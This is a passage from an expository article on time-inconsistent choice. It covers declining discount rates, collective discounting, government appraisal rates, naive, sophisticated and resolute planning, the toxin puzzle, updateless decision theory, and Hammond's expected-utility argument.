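At first the average shrinks at about 3 percent a year, halfway between the two rates. After a century, the weight at 5 percent has almost vanished and the weight at 1 percent makes up 98 percent of what remains, so the average shrinks at close to 1 percent a year.

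The same thing happens with any mixture. If the discount factors are γ₁, γ₂ and so on, and they start with shares w₁, w₂ and so on, then

D(k+1)/D(k) = (w₁γ₁ᵏ·γ₁ + w₂γ₂ᵏ·γ₂ + …)/(w₁γ₁ᵏ + w₂γ₂ᵏ + …).

This is an average of the discount factors, each weighted in proportion to wγᵏ. The largest factor gains weight as k grows, so the discount rate falls towards the lowest rate in the mixture.

### An unknown risk of death

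Suppose an agent cares equally about every date on which it is alive. Its chance of surviving each year is constant, but it doesn't know whether that chance is 1/1.01 or 1/1.05 (a yearly risk of death of about 1 or 5 percent), and it thinks the two are equally likely. It weights a reward k years away by its chance of living to receive it, which is the average in the table.

This agent considers a project that costs 100 units of utility in year 100 and returns 102 units a year later. At the start, the cost is worth 18.87 and the return 19.04, so it plans to invest. Surviving to year 100 is evidence that its risk is low, because about 370 out of 1,000 low-risk agents live that long, compared with about 8 out of 1,000 high-risk agents. If it survives, the agent should therefore be 98 percent sure that its risk is low. Its chance of surviving one more year is then about 0.989, so the return is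 worth about 100.9, which is more than the cost of 100, and the agent invests as planned.

The plan holds because the updated weight on any later date t is D(t)/D(100), the chance of living until t given survival to year 100. Every weight is 5.3 times its original value, so the weights stay in the same proportions, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires. If the agent ignored the evidence and still thought the two risks equally likely in year 100, it would discount the return at 3 percent and abandon the project.

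The agent's preferences are not time-invariant. At the start it would refuse to pay 100 immediately for 102 a year later, but after a century it would accept. Long survival makes it more patient without changing what it cares about. Drouhin credits H. S. Burness with a 1976 proof that plans stay consistent in every model where an agent maximises expected utility over an uncertain lifetime.

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used an unknown risk to explain why people in experiments seem to discount at falling rates. The risk in this case is that the reward will disappear before it arrives. A known, constant risk λ justifies geometric discounting with weights e^(−λk). If λ is unknown, and the agent's probabilities for it follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, the average weight is

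∫₀^∞ e^(−λk)·(1/κ)·e^(−λ/κ) dλ = 1/(1 + κk),

which is exactly the hyperbolic formula.

Someone who discounts for this reason does not reverse their choice between $100 on one day and $110 the next. With κ equal to 0.2 per day, their answers on day 0 match those of the hyperbolic discounter who later takes the $100 on day 30. But if both offers still stand on day 30, they lower their estimate of the daily risk from 0.2 to about 0.03. Tomorrow's $110 is then worth about $107 to them, so they wait.

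For this reason, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, reject Sozou's model as an explanation of actual changes of mind. In their example, people in February would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but they put it off when April 1 comes. In Sozou's model, people discount the later task because they might never have to do it, for instance if Congress repeals the tax laws. If Congress hasn't done so by April 1, repeal should seem less likely, and people should be more determined not to postpone.

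Dasgupta and Maskin propose that the uncertainty is about when a reward will arrive. Their example is a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes. Suppose the raspberries would provide 100 calories and should ripen on day 10, while the blackberries would provide 125 and should ripen on day 20. Each fruit has a 4 percent chance of ripening on each earlier day, and a daily risk of about 5 percent that crows will eat it first. At the start, the blackberries are worth about 72 calories to the bird and the raspberries about 68, because the blackberries will probably ripen early. If neither fruit has ripened just before day 10, the raspberries are worth almost 100 calories and the blackberries only about 91, so the bird does best to switch to the raspberries.

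The bird changes its mind in response to evidence, and on day 0 it would have no reason to prevent that change. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals urges that suit such situations. The same urges mislead an animal when the delays are fixed, as in many laboratory experiments, and the reversal is inconsistent only in those cases.

### A planner with two citizens

Now suppose the two discount functions belong to two citizens, one who discounts at 1 percent a year and one at 5 percent. A planner decides for both by adding their discounted utilities with equal weights. At the start, the planner approves the project that costs 100 in year 100 and returns 102 a year later, because the average weights are the same as before. In year 100 the planner recalculates the sum, still with equal weights. The return is now worth only 99.1, so the planner rejects the project.

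The patient citizen always favours the project and the impatient one always opposes it, so neither has changed their mind. Judged from the start, the patient citizen gains 0.37 units and the impatient citizen loses 0.02, because someone who discounts at 5 percent barely cares about an event a century away. Judged from year 100, the gain is 0.99 and the loss is 2.86.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that a group cannot solve the problem by changing how it combines its members' preferences. In their model, members share a single stream of consumption and discount it geometrically, but not all at the same rate. Each member's utility increases smoothly with consumption, and a smooth collective utility function represents the group's ranking of streams. The theorem requires two further properties.

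- Unanimity: if every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- Time consistency in Jackson and Yariv's sense: the group's ranking is stationary, and it ignores dates on which the two streams are the same.

They prove that the group must then use one member's discount factor. If no two members have the same discount factor, that member is a dictator, meaning that the group's ranking is the same as that member's.

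A compromise rate fails because it can go against everyone's wishes. In Jackson and Yariv's example, one member cares only about the first date (a discount factor of 0), another cares equally about all dates (a factor of 1), and the group uses a factor of 1/2. A proposal would add 1 unit of utility at the first date, take away 6 at the second and add 6 at the third. The impatient member gains 1, and the patient member gains 1 − 6 + 6 = 1. With the group's factor of 1/2, the proposal is worth 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the group rejects it.

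Majority voting doesn't help either. Suppose a third member has a discount factor of 1/2, and a second proposal would add 2, take away 6 and add 3. The impatient and patient members prefer the first proposal to no change, the impatient and middle members prefer the second proposal to the first, and the middle and patient members prefer no change to the second proposal. The group can therefore keep voting to switch among these three options forever.

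Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, accept Jackson and Yariv's theorem but deny that such groups must be inconsistent. Jackson and Yariv use "time consistency" to mean stationarity combined with time invariance, and their theorem shows that the group's preferences cannot be stationary. By Halevy's result, preferences that are not stationary can be time-invariant or time-consistent, but not both. Jackson and Yariv assumed time invariance, meaning that the group evaluates streams in the same way at every date, so the group's preferences had to be inconsistent.

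A planner can keep its plans by giving up time invariance. Millner and Heal prove that, when the planner adds up weighted utilities, citizen i's weight at date τ must be proportional to wᵢγᵢ^τ, where wᵢ is the citizen's original weight and γᵢ is the citizen's discount factor. In the example, the patient citizen's share rises from 50 percent to 98 percent in year 100, and the planner goes ahead with the project. The agent with the unknown risk of death reaches the same odds after a century, but it has evidence for its new weights, while the planner needs some other justification for adopting them.

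Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which people chose between streams of payments for others, each with an assigned discount factor. Three quarters of these planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that nobody in the experiment had a chance to revise an earlier choice. The results are strong evidence against stationarity but can't show whether the planners would have kept to a plan.

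### When should the patient count for more?

Millner and Heal defend the changing weights with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A planner gives them equal shares, but Ada is less patient, and ten years later she has spent much more of hers than Bertha has. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and divide what is left equally again, giving Ada some of Bertha's savings. Millner and Heal believe most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

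One can think of the consistent planner as keeping the twins' weights fixed but applying them to each twin's total utility since the inheritance. Ada discounts her seventies heavily compared with her sixties, so her seventies add little to her total. Her influence over the remaining money shrinks because the planner gave more weight to her wishes about the earlier years.

A market can have a similar effect. HET Website quotes Ramsey's prediction that if two dynasties discount at different rates and can lend to each other, the thrifty one will end up "enjoying bliss" and the improvident one "at the subsistence level". Keeping to the original plan can therefore be harsh, especially on descendants who never agreed to it.

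Millner and Heal's second example is a nation that discovers enough oil to last for generations. The citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract, and some care more than others about future generations. The impatient citizens of the next century will not have enjoyed the oil extracted in this one, so the reason for accepting a smaller say in Ada's story doesn't apply to them. Millner and Heal expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, which would make the nation inconsistent. This is a prediction, not an ethical standard. A planner could remain consistent by counting the lifetime utility of everyone who will ever live, but the living would then have to set aside their own views about how much later generations matter.

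A long-lived institution can thus drop its plans even though every member discounts at a constant rate and the mix of opinions never changes. A single person may have the same problem. Jackson and Yariv suggest that people balance several motives, some more patient than others, and a person who weighs them the same way every day will behave like the time-invariant planner. But as with the twins, the one who must be patient now also enjoyed the earlier indulgence.

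### How governments discount over centuries

The UK government has used falling discount rates since 2003 in the Green Book, its guidance on appraising public projects. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the Green Book, sets a rate of 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3.0 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent for years 76 to 125. At these rates, a benefit of £1 million in year 125 is worth about £27,000 today, twice what it would be worth at a constant 3.5 percent. The 3.5 percent consists of 0.5 for pure time preference, 1 for catastrophic risk and 2 because people will probably be richer later. The Treasury says the rate declines because these parameters are uncertain.

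The economist Martin Weitzman argued for this kind of decline in 1998. If the rate for the next century could be 1 percent or 5 percent, with equal probability, then £1 in a hundred years is worth either 37 pence or less than 1 penny today. The average is about 19 pence, so a project that costs £1 now is worthwhile if it returns at least £5.30 in a hundred years. That average implies a rate of about 1.7 percent over the century, and the rate falls towards 1 percent for longer periods.

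In 2004, Christian Gollier pointed out that we could just as well average future values. If we invest £1 instead of spending it on the project, it grows to either £2.70 or £131.50 in a hundred years. The average is £67.10, so the project must return at least that much. This implies a discount rate of about 4.3 percent, which rises towards 5 percent for longer periods. Both methods use the same probabilities, but a project that returns £20 passes if we average present values and fails if we average future values.

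Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. Neither average accounts for how much an extra pound is worth to people in each case. Suppose wealth grows at the interest rate and a pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. People in a hundred years will be about 49 times richer if the rate is 5 percent than if it is 1 percent, so each pound of the £131.50 should count for much less than each pound of the £2.70. With these weights, the average future value falls from £67.10 to £5.30, which is Weitzman's answer. Under other assumptions about wealth and utility, the threshold changes, but the two methods still agree once each pound has the right weight. If the uncertain rate will persist, the discount rate falls with distance into the future.

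The Green Book's falling schedule can still lead a government to drop its plans, because it counts years from the date of the appraisal. Consider a project that will cost £100 million in year 80 and return £103 million in year 81. It passes today because the rate between those years is 2.5 percent. If officials use the same table in year 80, the rate for the coming year will be 3.5 percent, and they will cancel the project. Uncertainty cannot justify both decisions. If officials in year 80 will use 3.5 percent whatever they have learned by then, the rate for that year is not uncertain, and today's officials should use 3.5 percent too. The falling schedule makes sense only if later officials will revise it as they learn more. They may still cancel the project if growth has been fast, but today's plan can allow for that.

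In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend updating the rates at least every five years. From data on UK consumption since 1830, they find that ordinary fluctuations in growth justify hardly any decline in the rate. The possibility of persistently lower growth justifies a fall of about 0.75 percentage points over a century. They propose rates of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.25 percent for the three periods, which would raise the present value of the £1 million in year 125 to about £45,000. For later years they recommend studying a project's effects on welfare directly, because small errors in the rate compound into large ones. The Treasury has since announced that it will cut the main rate to 3 percent, as the radio station WDEZ reported.

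Regular updates do not remove every source of inconsistency, because part of the rate is an ethical judgement. Freeman and Groom keep pure time preference at 0.5 percent, but they note that some accounts of welfare require it to be zero, and data on growth cannot settle that disagreement. In 2001, Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which rate to use and averaged their answers. The answers may have been estimates of the same unknown quantity, in which case later evidence should favour some over others. But if the economists were expressing different values, a government that takes a new average at every review is in the same position as the planner with two citizens.

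## What should an agent do if it foresees changing its mind?

An agent that expects to abandon its plan can limit its choice to plans that its later self will carry out, or it can make its later self unable to choose differently. Strotz described both responses in 1955. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third, which is to adopt the best plan and keep to it.

### One case, four ways to choose

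Lattimore and Hutter give a small example in which these agents act differently. An agent receives rewards in three periods. In the first period, it weights the three rewards by 2, 1 and 2. In the second, it will weight the remaining two by 3 and 1, so it will have become much less patient. It can stop at once and receive 4, with nothing afterwards, or go on, receive 1, and then choose between 3 followed by nothing and 1 followed by 3.

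By the first self's weights, the possible streams of rewards have these values:

- (4, 0, 0) is worth 2×4 = 8.
- (1, 3, 0) is worth 2×1 + 1×3 = 5.
- (1, 1, 3) is worth 2×1 + 1×1 + 2×3 = 9.

The best plan is therefore to go on and then be patient. But the second self values the immediate 3 at 3×3 = 9 and the patient option at 3×1 + 1×3 = 6, so it prefers the immediate 3.

A *naive* chooser follows whichever plan currently looks best and assumes it will stick to that plan. It goes on, changes its mind, and ends up with the stream its first self likes least. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts that going on will lead to (1, 3, 0), so it stops at once. A *precommitting* chooser goes on, but first makes sure its second self cannot take the 3 or will not want to. A *resolute* chooser also goes on, and in the second period it turns down the 3 because it had planned to.

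| Chooser | Rewards | Worth to the first self | Worth to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Sophisticated | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Precommitting | 1, 1, 3 | 9, minus the cost of binding itself | 6 |
| Resolute | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The last column counts only the rewards still to come in the second period.

A naive agent can do far worse than this over a longer life. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) describes a smoker who discounts hyperbolically and finds quitting harder the longer he smokes. If he never quits, he suffers the full amount in a painful death. Suppose quitting today causes 1 unit of suffering, and that this amount grows by about 65 percent a year. With time in years and κ equal to 1, he discounts suffering a year away by half. Quitting in a year therefore seems only 1.65/2, or about 0.82, times as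 bad as quitting today, so he plans to wait a year. He makes the same plan every day and never quits. With ten years to live, he would judge never quitting to be more than 13 times as bad as quitting at once, but he doesn't think he is choosing between those two because he always expects to quit in a year.

Sophistication requires the agent to know how its weights will change. Suppose the agent in the three-period case thinks it will stay patient with probability p. Going on is then worth 9p + 5(1−p), which is more than 8 only if p is above 3/4. An agent that overestimates p may therefore go on when it should stop.

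The table also shows the most an agent should give up to bind itself. Binding raises the first self's total from 8 to 9, and the first reward has a weight of 2, so the limit is half a unit of that reward. A naive agent would give up nothing, since it sees no need to bind itself. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou distinguishes between removing an option and making it less attractive in *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). Odysseus removed an option when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Someone who joins a pension scheme with a penalty for withdrawals can still take the money out and spend it, but the penalty makes that less attractive.

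### A game between successive selves

Strotz called the sophisticated method "consistent planning". The agent rejects every plan it would later abandon and chooses the best of the rest. The economist Robert Pollak developed the idea in 1968. In his version, each self chooses what is best by its own preferences, given what the later selves will do. If there is a last decision, we can work out what the last self will choose, then what the self before it will choose, and so on back to the present.

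One approach treats an agent's life as a game between its selves at different times. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, each time step has its own player, who chooses only the action at that step but judges the whole stream of rewards by its own weights. A policy is a *subgame perfect equilibrium* if, after any history, no player could do better by changing its own action while the others kept to the policy. The players could agree on such a policy at the start, and none would later have a reason to deviate from it.

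Such an agent need not behave like a maximiser with any fixed set of weights. Lattimore and Hutter show this by changing one number in the three-period case. Suppose the impatient option in the second period pays 1 instead of 3. The second self now prefers to be patient, since 3×1 + 1×3 is more than 3×1, so the first self can safely go on and get 9. When the impatient option pays 3, the first self stops and gets 8. So improving an option the first self never wanted changes the first self's choice and leaves it worse off. An agent that maximised a single weighted sum would make both of these choices only if it were indifferent between stopping and going on in both versions.

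Working backwards is impossible if there is no last decision. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, and if the expected value of the far future shrinks to zero under every self's weights. They first ignore all rewards after some date, so that working backwards gives an equilibrium, and then move that date later and later. Since only finitely many policies are possible over any fixed number of steps, some sequence of these equilibria agrees on longer and longer stretches from the start, and so approaches a single policy. No self can gain by departing from that policy, because it differs from some equilibrium in the sequence only in a future too distant to matter to that self.

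The equilibrium in the theorem need not be unique. The agent with the two-step horizon, which earns nothing when naive because it keeps putting off cashing in, has exactly two equilibria when sophisticated. In one, it would cash in at every odd-numbered step, so it takes 1/2 at once. In the other, it would cash in at every even-numbered step, so it waits once and takes 2/3. Each self cashes in if it expects the next self to wait, because any payment after the next step is beyond its horizon. It waits if it expects the next self to cash in, because the next payment is larger.

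The first self prefers the second equilibrium and can begin it by waiting. But the next self will cash in only if it expects the self after it to wait, so all the selves need the same expectations. Lattimore and Hutter are surprised that so few people have studied how the selves would settle on one equilibrium, and they see this problem as a reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

Huang and Nguyen-Huu suggest that an agent could start with a habit, perhaps the naive one, and ask at each date whether it would be better to stop or continue if all its later selves followed that habit. The answers form a new policy, and the agent asks the same question about that. Under certain conditions, one of which is that impatience decreases with delay, the process ends in an equilibrium, and agents that start with different habits may reach different equilibria. The process may never end if impatience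 increases with delay, as it does for the agent with the two-step horizon, which counts the next step in full and the one after that not at all. If this agent starts with the habit of always waiting, its best reply is to cash in at once, but its best reply to always cashing in is to wait, so it alternates between the two forever.

Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on what the selves can respond to. Ekeland and Lazrak note that Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari constructed a simple game in 1973 that has no equilibrium in which each self responds only to the current state, such as how much wealth is left. Later work by Steven Goldman and Christopher Harris showed that equilibria exist if the selves can also respond to what earlier selves did. Lattimore and Hutter's policies allow this because they depend on the whole history.

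In Ekeland and Lazrak's model, a series of governments decides how much a country should save. The model has a continuous range of equilibria, each leading to a different long-run level of capital. A government has less reason to save if it expects its successors to save little. If all the governments could agree on an equilibrium, they would choose the one that leads to the most capital.

Some equilibria are simple to describe. Mbodji (2026), in *Time consistent portfolio strategies for a general utility function*, studies an investor who divides their wealth between a stock, a savings account and spending, and whose discount rate is not constant. Under some conditions on the investor's attitude to risk, the equilibrium strategy is the same as the best strategy of an ordinary investor with a different discount rate. That rate is an average of the investor's rates for all future dates up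 to a fixed horizon, with each date weighted by the discounted utility that an extra pound of wealth today would add on that date. The average and the strategy depend on each other, so Mbodji starts with a guess and recalculates until they agree. The resulting rate varies with the investor's age and wealth, so the investor still doesn't behave like someone with a constant rate.

### The potential addict

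The agents so far have changed their minds only because time passed. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* recounts a 1976 example from the economist Peter Hammond, in which a person's own choice causes the change. The person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. Their second choice is never to take it, and their last is to become an addict. But once they have started, they will be addicted and will prefer to continue.

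A naive person starts taking a drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person sees that they could not stop later and never starts. A resolute person takes the drug for a while and then stops as planned, which is the outcome all three wanted at the start.

Hammond argued that the cause of the reversal doesn't change the structure of the problem. But it does affect how believable each response is. An agent that can turn down 3 units of reward because it planned to might not be able to overcome an addiction that way. If it can't, resolve is not one of its options, and an agent that relies on resolve anyway is choosing naively, even if it has promised to keep to its plan.

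### Why keep to a plan you no longer like?

Even if the agent has the willpower to keep to its plan, it may not have a reason to. In the second period of Lattimore and Hutter's case, the agent can choose an option it values at 9, but the plan requires one it values at 6. The agent faces no penalty for breaking the plan, and the self that made the plan no longer exists.

McClennen answers that both selves do better if the agent is resolute than if it is sophisticated. The sophisticated agent stops at once, which gives the first self 8 and the second nothing. The resolute agent gives them 9 and 6. If the second self could not be trusted to keep to the plan, it would never have had the choice between 9 and 6. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a similar test for plans, in which the agent keeps to its resolution unless doing so will leave it worse off than if it had never made one. The second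 self would have had 0 without the resolution and gets 6 by keeping to it, so it turns down the extra 3.

In Hammond's case, the addict prefers continuing to stopping, but Hammond doesn't say whether the addict would rather stop now than never have started. We would need to know this to apply the argument. The resolution benefits both the earlier and later selves if the addict has that preference, but otherwise it benefits the earlier self and harms the later one.

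In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma (2017) argues that both answers fail if what is rational depends on the agent's present preferences. Gauthier justifies his rule on the ground that following it best serves the agent's preferences. But the second self has different preferences, which would be better served by a rule that leads the first self to go on and then lets the second take the 3. Gauthier later pointed out that a person who is tempted now may still want to resist similar temptations in future, and so has reason to adopt a general rule of resisting. Thoma replies that such a person would prefer a rule with a single exception for today.

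McClennen's argument compares an agent's earlier and later selves to people who cooperate for mutual benefit, and Thoma questions the comparison. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the plan. It is in the position of a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested half his field and expects help in return. The farmer may think it decent to help, but he made no bargain. If the selves are one agent at different times, that agent has changed its mind, and we don't normally think that people must act on preferences they have given up. The argument needs the selves to be close enough that the earlier one's resolution binds the later one, yet separate enough that the later one's new preferences don't replace the old ones, and Thoma doubts that they can be both.

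One could respond that people who give in to temptation have not really changed what they want. Someone who plans to watch one episode of a television series on a break, watches two, and then wishes they had stopped at one may have wanted to get back to work all along. If so, as Thoma points out, they should stop after the first episode simply because stopping serves what they want, and no special theory of resolve is needed. The same reasoning can also count against the earlier plan. In Andreou's example, a woman resolves to give birth without an epidural but asks for one during labour. Her preference at that moment may well be a better guide to what she cares about than her earlier one.

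This response doesn't help the agent in the three-period case, because its values consist only of its weights. If they really change from one period to the next, no deeper preference makes the second self's choice a mistake. Thoma does find resolve useful in one special case, when an agent's underlying desires permit more than one ranking of its options. Such an agent does better to keep to one permissible ranking than to switch between them and end up with something worse on all of them.

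Sticking to old plans becomes a bigger problem the longer an agent lives. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that a resolute agent that could adopt a plan for its whole life would have to follow it forever, even if its preferences changed entirely. A rule that sensibly makes someone log off social media after five minutes would also make a seventy-year-old carry out the ambitions they had as a teenager. Whether an agent should resist such changes in its values is a separate question, but resolve alone does not help the agent tell them apart from temptation.

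Pettigrew prefers a compromise in which each self decides by a weighted average of all the selves' utilities. With equal weights, stopping at once in the three-period case scores (8+0)/2 = 4, the impatient stream scores (5+9)/2 = 7, and the patient one scores (9+6)/2 = 7.5. The second self should therefore be patient. But if we double the second self's utilities, which changes none of its own choices, the impatient stream scores higher, 11.5 to 10.5. The method works only if we can compare how much things matter to different selves, and we cannot learn that from what each would choose.

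### Bratman on plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman defends sticking to plans without giving past preferences authority over present ones. He starts from the fact that people use plans to organise their lives and coordinate with others, which they could not do if they reconsidered everything at each step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks a person has some reason to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. He also thinks they should consider how they will see the matter once the plan is finished, or at suitable points along the way, and normally avoid changes they will regret.

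The first requirement is useful when neither of two options is better than the other, and they are not equally good either. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are too different to rank. Abraham could then reasonably set out for the mountain, and could reasonably turn back when he gets there. But if he does both, he damages Isaac's trust for nothing, which is worse than never having set out. Having a plan gives him a reason not to reopen the question halfway.

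The second requirement applies to temptation. A person who spends this month's pension contribution will later wish they had saved it, and Bratman thinks this future regret should count in their decision now. Because this reason to keep the plan comes from the future self, it avoids the objection that the self who made the plan is gone. The requirement also distinguishes a passing temptation from a lasting change. It doesn't support keeping the teenager's plan if the seventy-year-old will never regret dropping it.

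Anticipated regret is not always a good guide. In Lattimore and Hutter's case, the agent in the third period can receive 3 or nothing, depending on what the second self did. If it cares only about future rewards, it will wish the second self had been patient, but it would wish the same of any earlier self that spent something it could have saved. Bratman accepts that regret can be misguided, so he doesn't treat avoiding it as an absolute rule. In later work he also moved away from the idea that a rational person sometimes acts against their present preferences, and suggested instead that there may be rational pressure to change those preferences to fit the plan.

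Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that a plan is often unnecessary. If you are browsing the web when you should be writing a memo, one more second will never determine whether you finish, but enough seconds will. You have to stop in time, but you don't have to decide beforehand when to stop. On their view, the goal of finishing the memo already permits you to pass up what you would most enjoy right now, and you only need to do so often enough.

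### When other people act on the plan first

All of these conflicts come from a change in preferences. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that an agent whose preferences never change can have the same problem if other people respond to what they expect it to do. In the paper's example, a government wants a flood plain to stay empty, but if people build houses there, its best option is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. Suppose an empty plain is worth 0 to the public, protected houses are worth −4 and unprotected houses are worth −10. The government announces that it will build no levees. But people know that once the houses are there, it will prefer −4 to −10, so they build, and the government builds the levees. A law against building on the plain would have kept it empty, with a value of 0.

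The government's values stay the same throughout. The threat to build no levees was useful only before people decided where to live, and they have already decided by the time the government has to carry it out. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* describes the same problem with promises not to bail out flood victims. Helping them is desirable after a flood, and the public has seen governments do it before, so the promise may not be credible without a binding rule.

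Patents work in a similar way. After someone has invented something, the public would benefit most if anyone could copy it, but few people would invest in inventions if they expected the government to cancel their patents. Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = normal unemployment + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation).

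Suppose that λ is 1, and that society's loss is the square of the inflation rate plus four times the unemployment rate. Whatever people expect, the policymaker gains by raising inflation to 2 percent, because up to that point a little more inflation adds less to the loss than the resulting fall in unemployment subtracts. People can work this out, so they expect 2 percent. Unemployment therefore stays at its normal level, and society has 2 percent inflation without any benefit from it. If the policymaker could bind itself to zero inflation, unemployment would be the same and the loss would be 4 units smaller.

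Like a sophisticated chooser, the policymaker in this example makes the best choice at each stage given how it will choose later. Kydland and Prescott explain that this method fails because nothing makes later policymakers consider how people's expectations of their policy affect decisions today. In the three-period case, sophistication at least gave the first self the best outcome that its successor would go along with. Here the policymakers all want the same thing, but they still do worse than they would under a rule.

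For the same reason, Thoma's main objection to resolve doesn't apply here. A government that would really refuse to build levees is better off by its own unchanging preferences, because nobody builds on the plain and it never has to carry out the threat. The remaining difficulty is what it should do if somebody builds there anyway.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case in which the agent always has to go through with the unwanted act. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will be in your account before you are due to drink, and you may keep it whether or not you drink. By tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this tonight, you may find it impossible to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen conclude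 that it is rational to drink the toxin, because a person who reasons this way gets the million. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Bratman's test doesn't support drinking either, since someone who already has the money would hardly regret not drinking.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, extends this idea to agents that never made a plan. The agent follows the policy it would have judged best before it learned anything about its situation. The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in the same year. A being that can reliably predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the being asks you for $100. If the coin lands heads, the being pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails. You first hear about the game after the coin has landed tails.

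Paying now costs you $100 and gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. An updateless agent therefore pays. In most decisions, it would act like an agent that updates on what it has learned, because what happens in one situation doesn't usually depend on what the agent would have done in another. Here, what you receive on heads depends on the being's prediction of whether you would pay on tails.

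Critics object that you know the coin landed tails, so you can no longer get the $10,000. Defenders reply that anyone who expected to face such games would want to be the kind of agent that pays, and would become one if they could. Both sides assume that the agent values money the same way before and after the toss. If its values change, the theory must specify which values to use in judging the policy. If we use the first self's weights in Lattimore and Hutter's case, the theory recommends the patient stream, but the second self still has no reason of its own to prefer it.

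## Does consistency over time require maximising expected utility?

Most of the agents so far have ranked gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An agent that ranks gambles differently may drop its plans even if it never discounts the future and its tastes never change. Peter Hammond proved that, given a technical condition, only an agent that maximises expected utility can meet three requirements on choices made in stages. One requirement is that a choice must not depend on the part of the problem that the agent has already passed. Most of the debate is about whether a rational agent has to accept this requirement.

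### A reversal without impatience

In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, 80 percent of people chose 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure over an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When the choice was between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000, 65 percent chose the 20 percent chance of 4,000.

No utility function can produce both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires

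u($3,000) > 0.8·u($4,000).

The second requires 0.2·u($4,000) > 0.25·u($3,000). Multiplying both sides by 4 gives 0.8·u($4,000) > u($3,000), which contradicts the first. The two choices violate the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory. If an agent prefers X to Y, the axiom requires it to prefer a 25 percent chance of X to a 25 percent chance of Y, as long as it gets the same thing the other 75 percent of the time. The same applies to any other probability above zero.

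The same choice can be split into two stages. In the first, there is a 75 percent chance that the game ends and pays nothing. If it continues, the agent chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80 percent chance of $4,000. At the outset, planning to take the sure money gives a 25 percent chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives a 20 percent chance of $4,000. The agent prefers the latter, so it plans to gamble. But if it reaches the second stage, it prefers the $3,000, even though it has learned only that the game did not end, which is the case it had planned for.

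For example, suppose an agent values money in proportion to the amount and takes chances of 20 and 25 percent at face value, but treats an 80 percent chance as if it were 70 percent. The same rule makes gambling worth $800 and the sure money $750 at the outset, but gambling worth $2,800 and the sure money $3,000 at the second stage.

Kahneman and Tversky also described the two-stage game to people and asked them to choose before it began. This time, 78 percent chose the sure 3,000. Most people apparently ignored the first stage, and someone who does that will keep to their plan. The reversal happens to people who work out the overall odds before they plan.

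Unknown probabilities can cause the same trouble. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Suppose someone draws a ball and tells you whether it is yellow. If it is not, you choose between red and black. With these preferences, you would plan to choose red if yellow pays nothing, and black if yellow pays $100. But once you know the ball is not yellow, the choice is the same in both versions. Unless you still consider what yellow would have paid, you will not follow one of these plans.

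### Hammond's argument

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) studied rules for choosing in decision trees. A decision tree is a diagram of a problem that unfolds in stages, with branches for the agent's choices and for chance events. Each rule names at least one acceptable option at every choice point and has to meet three conditions.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every possible finite tree, including those the agent will never face.
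- Separability: the rule recommends the same options at a choice point whether the agent arrives there partway through a tree or starts there. Hammond calls this consistency, but it is not the same as the time consistency of plans.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same outcomes available with the same probabilities, acceptable choices lead to the same results in both, however different the trees' shapes.

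Hammond proved that an agent with such a rule must rank all gambles completely and transitively, and that its ranking must obey independence. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C.

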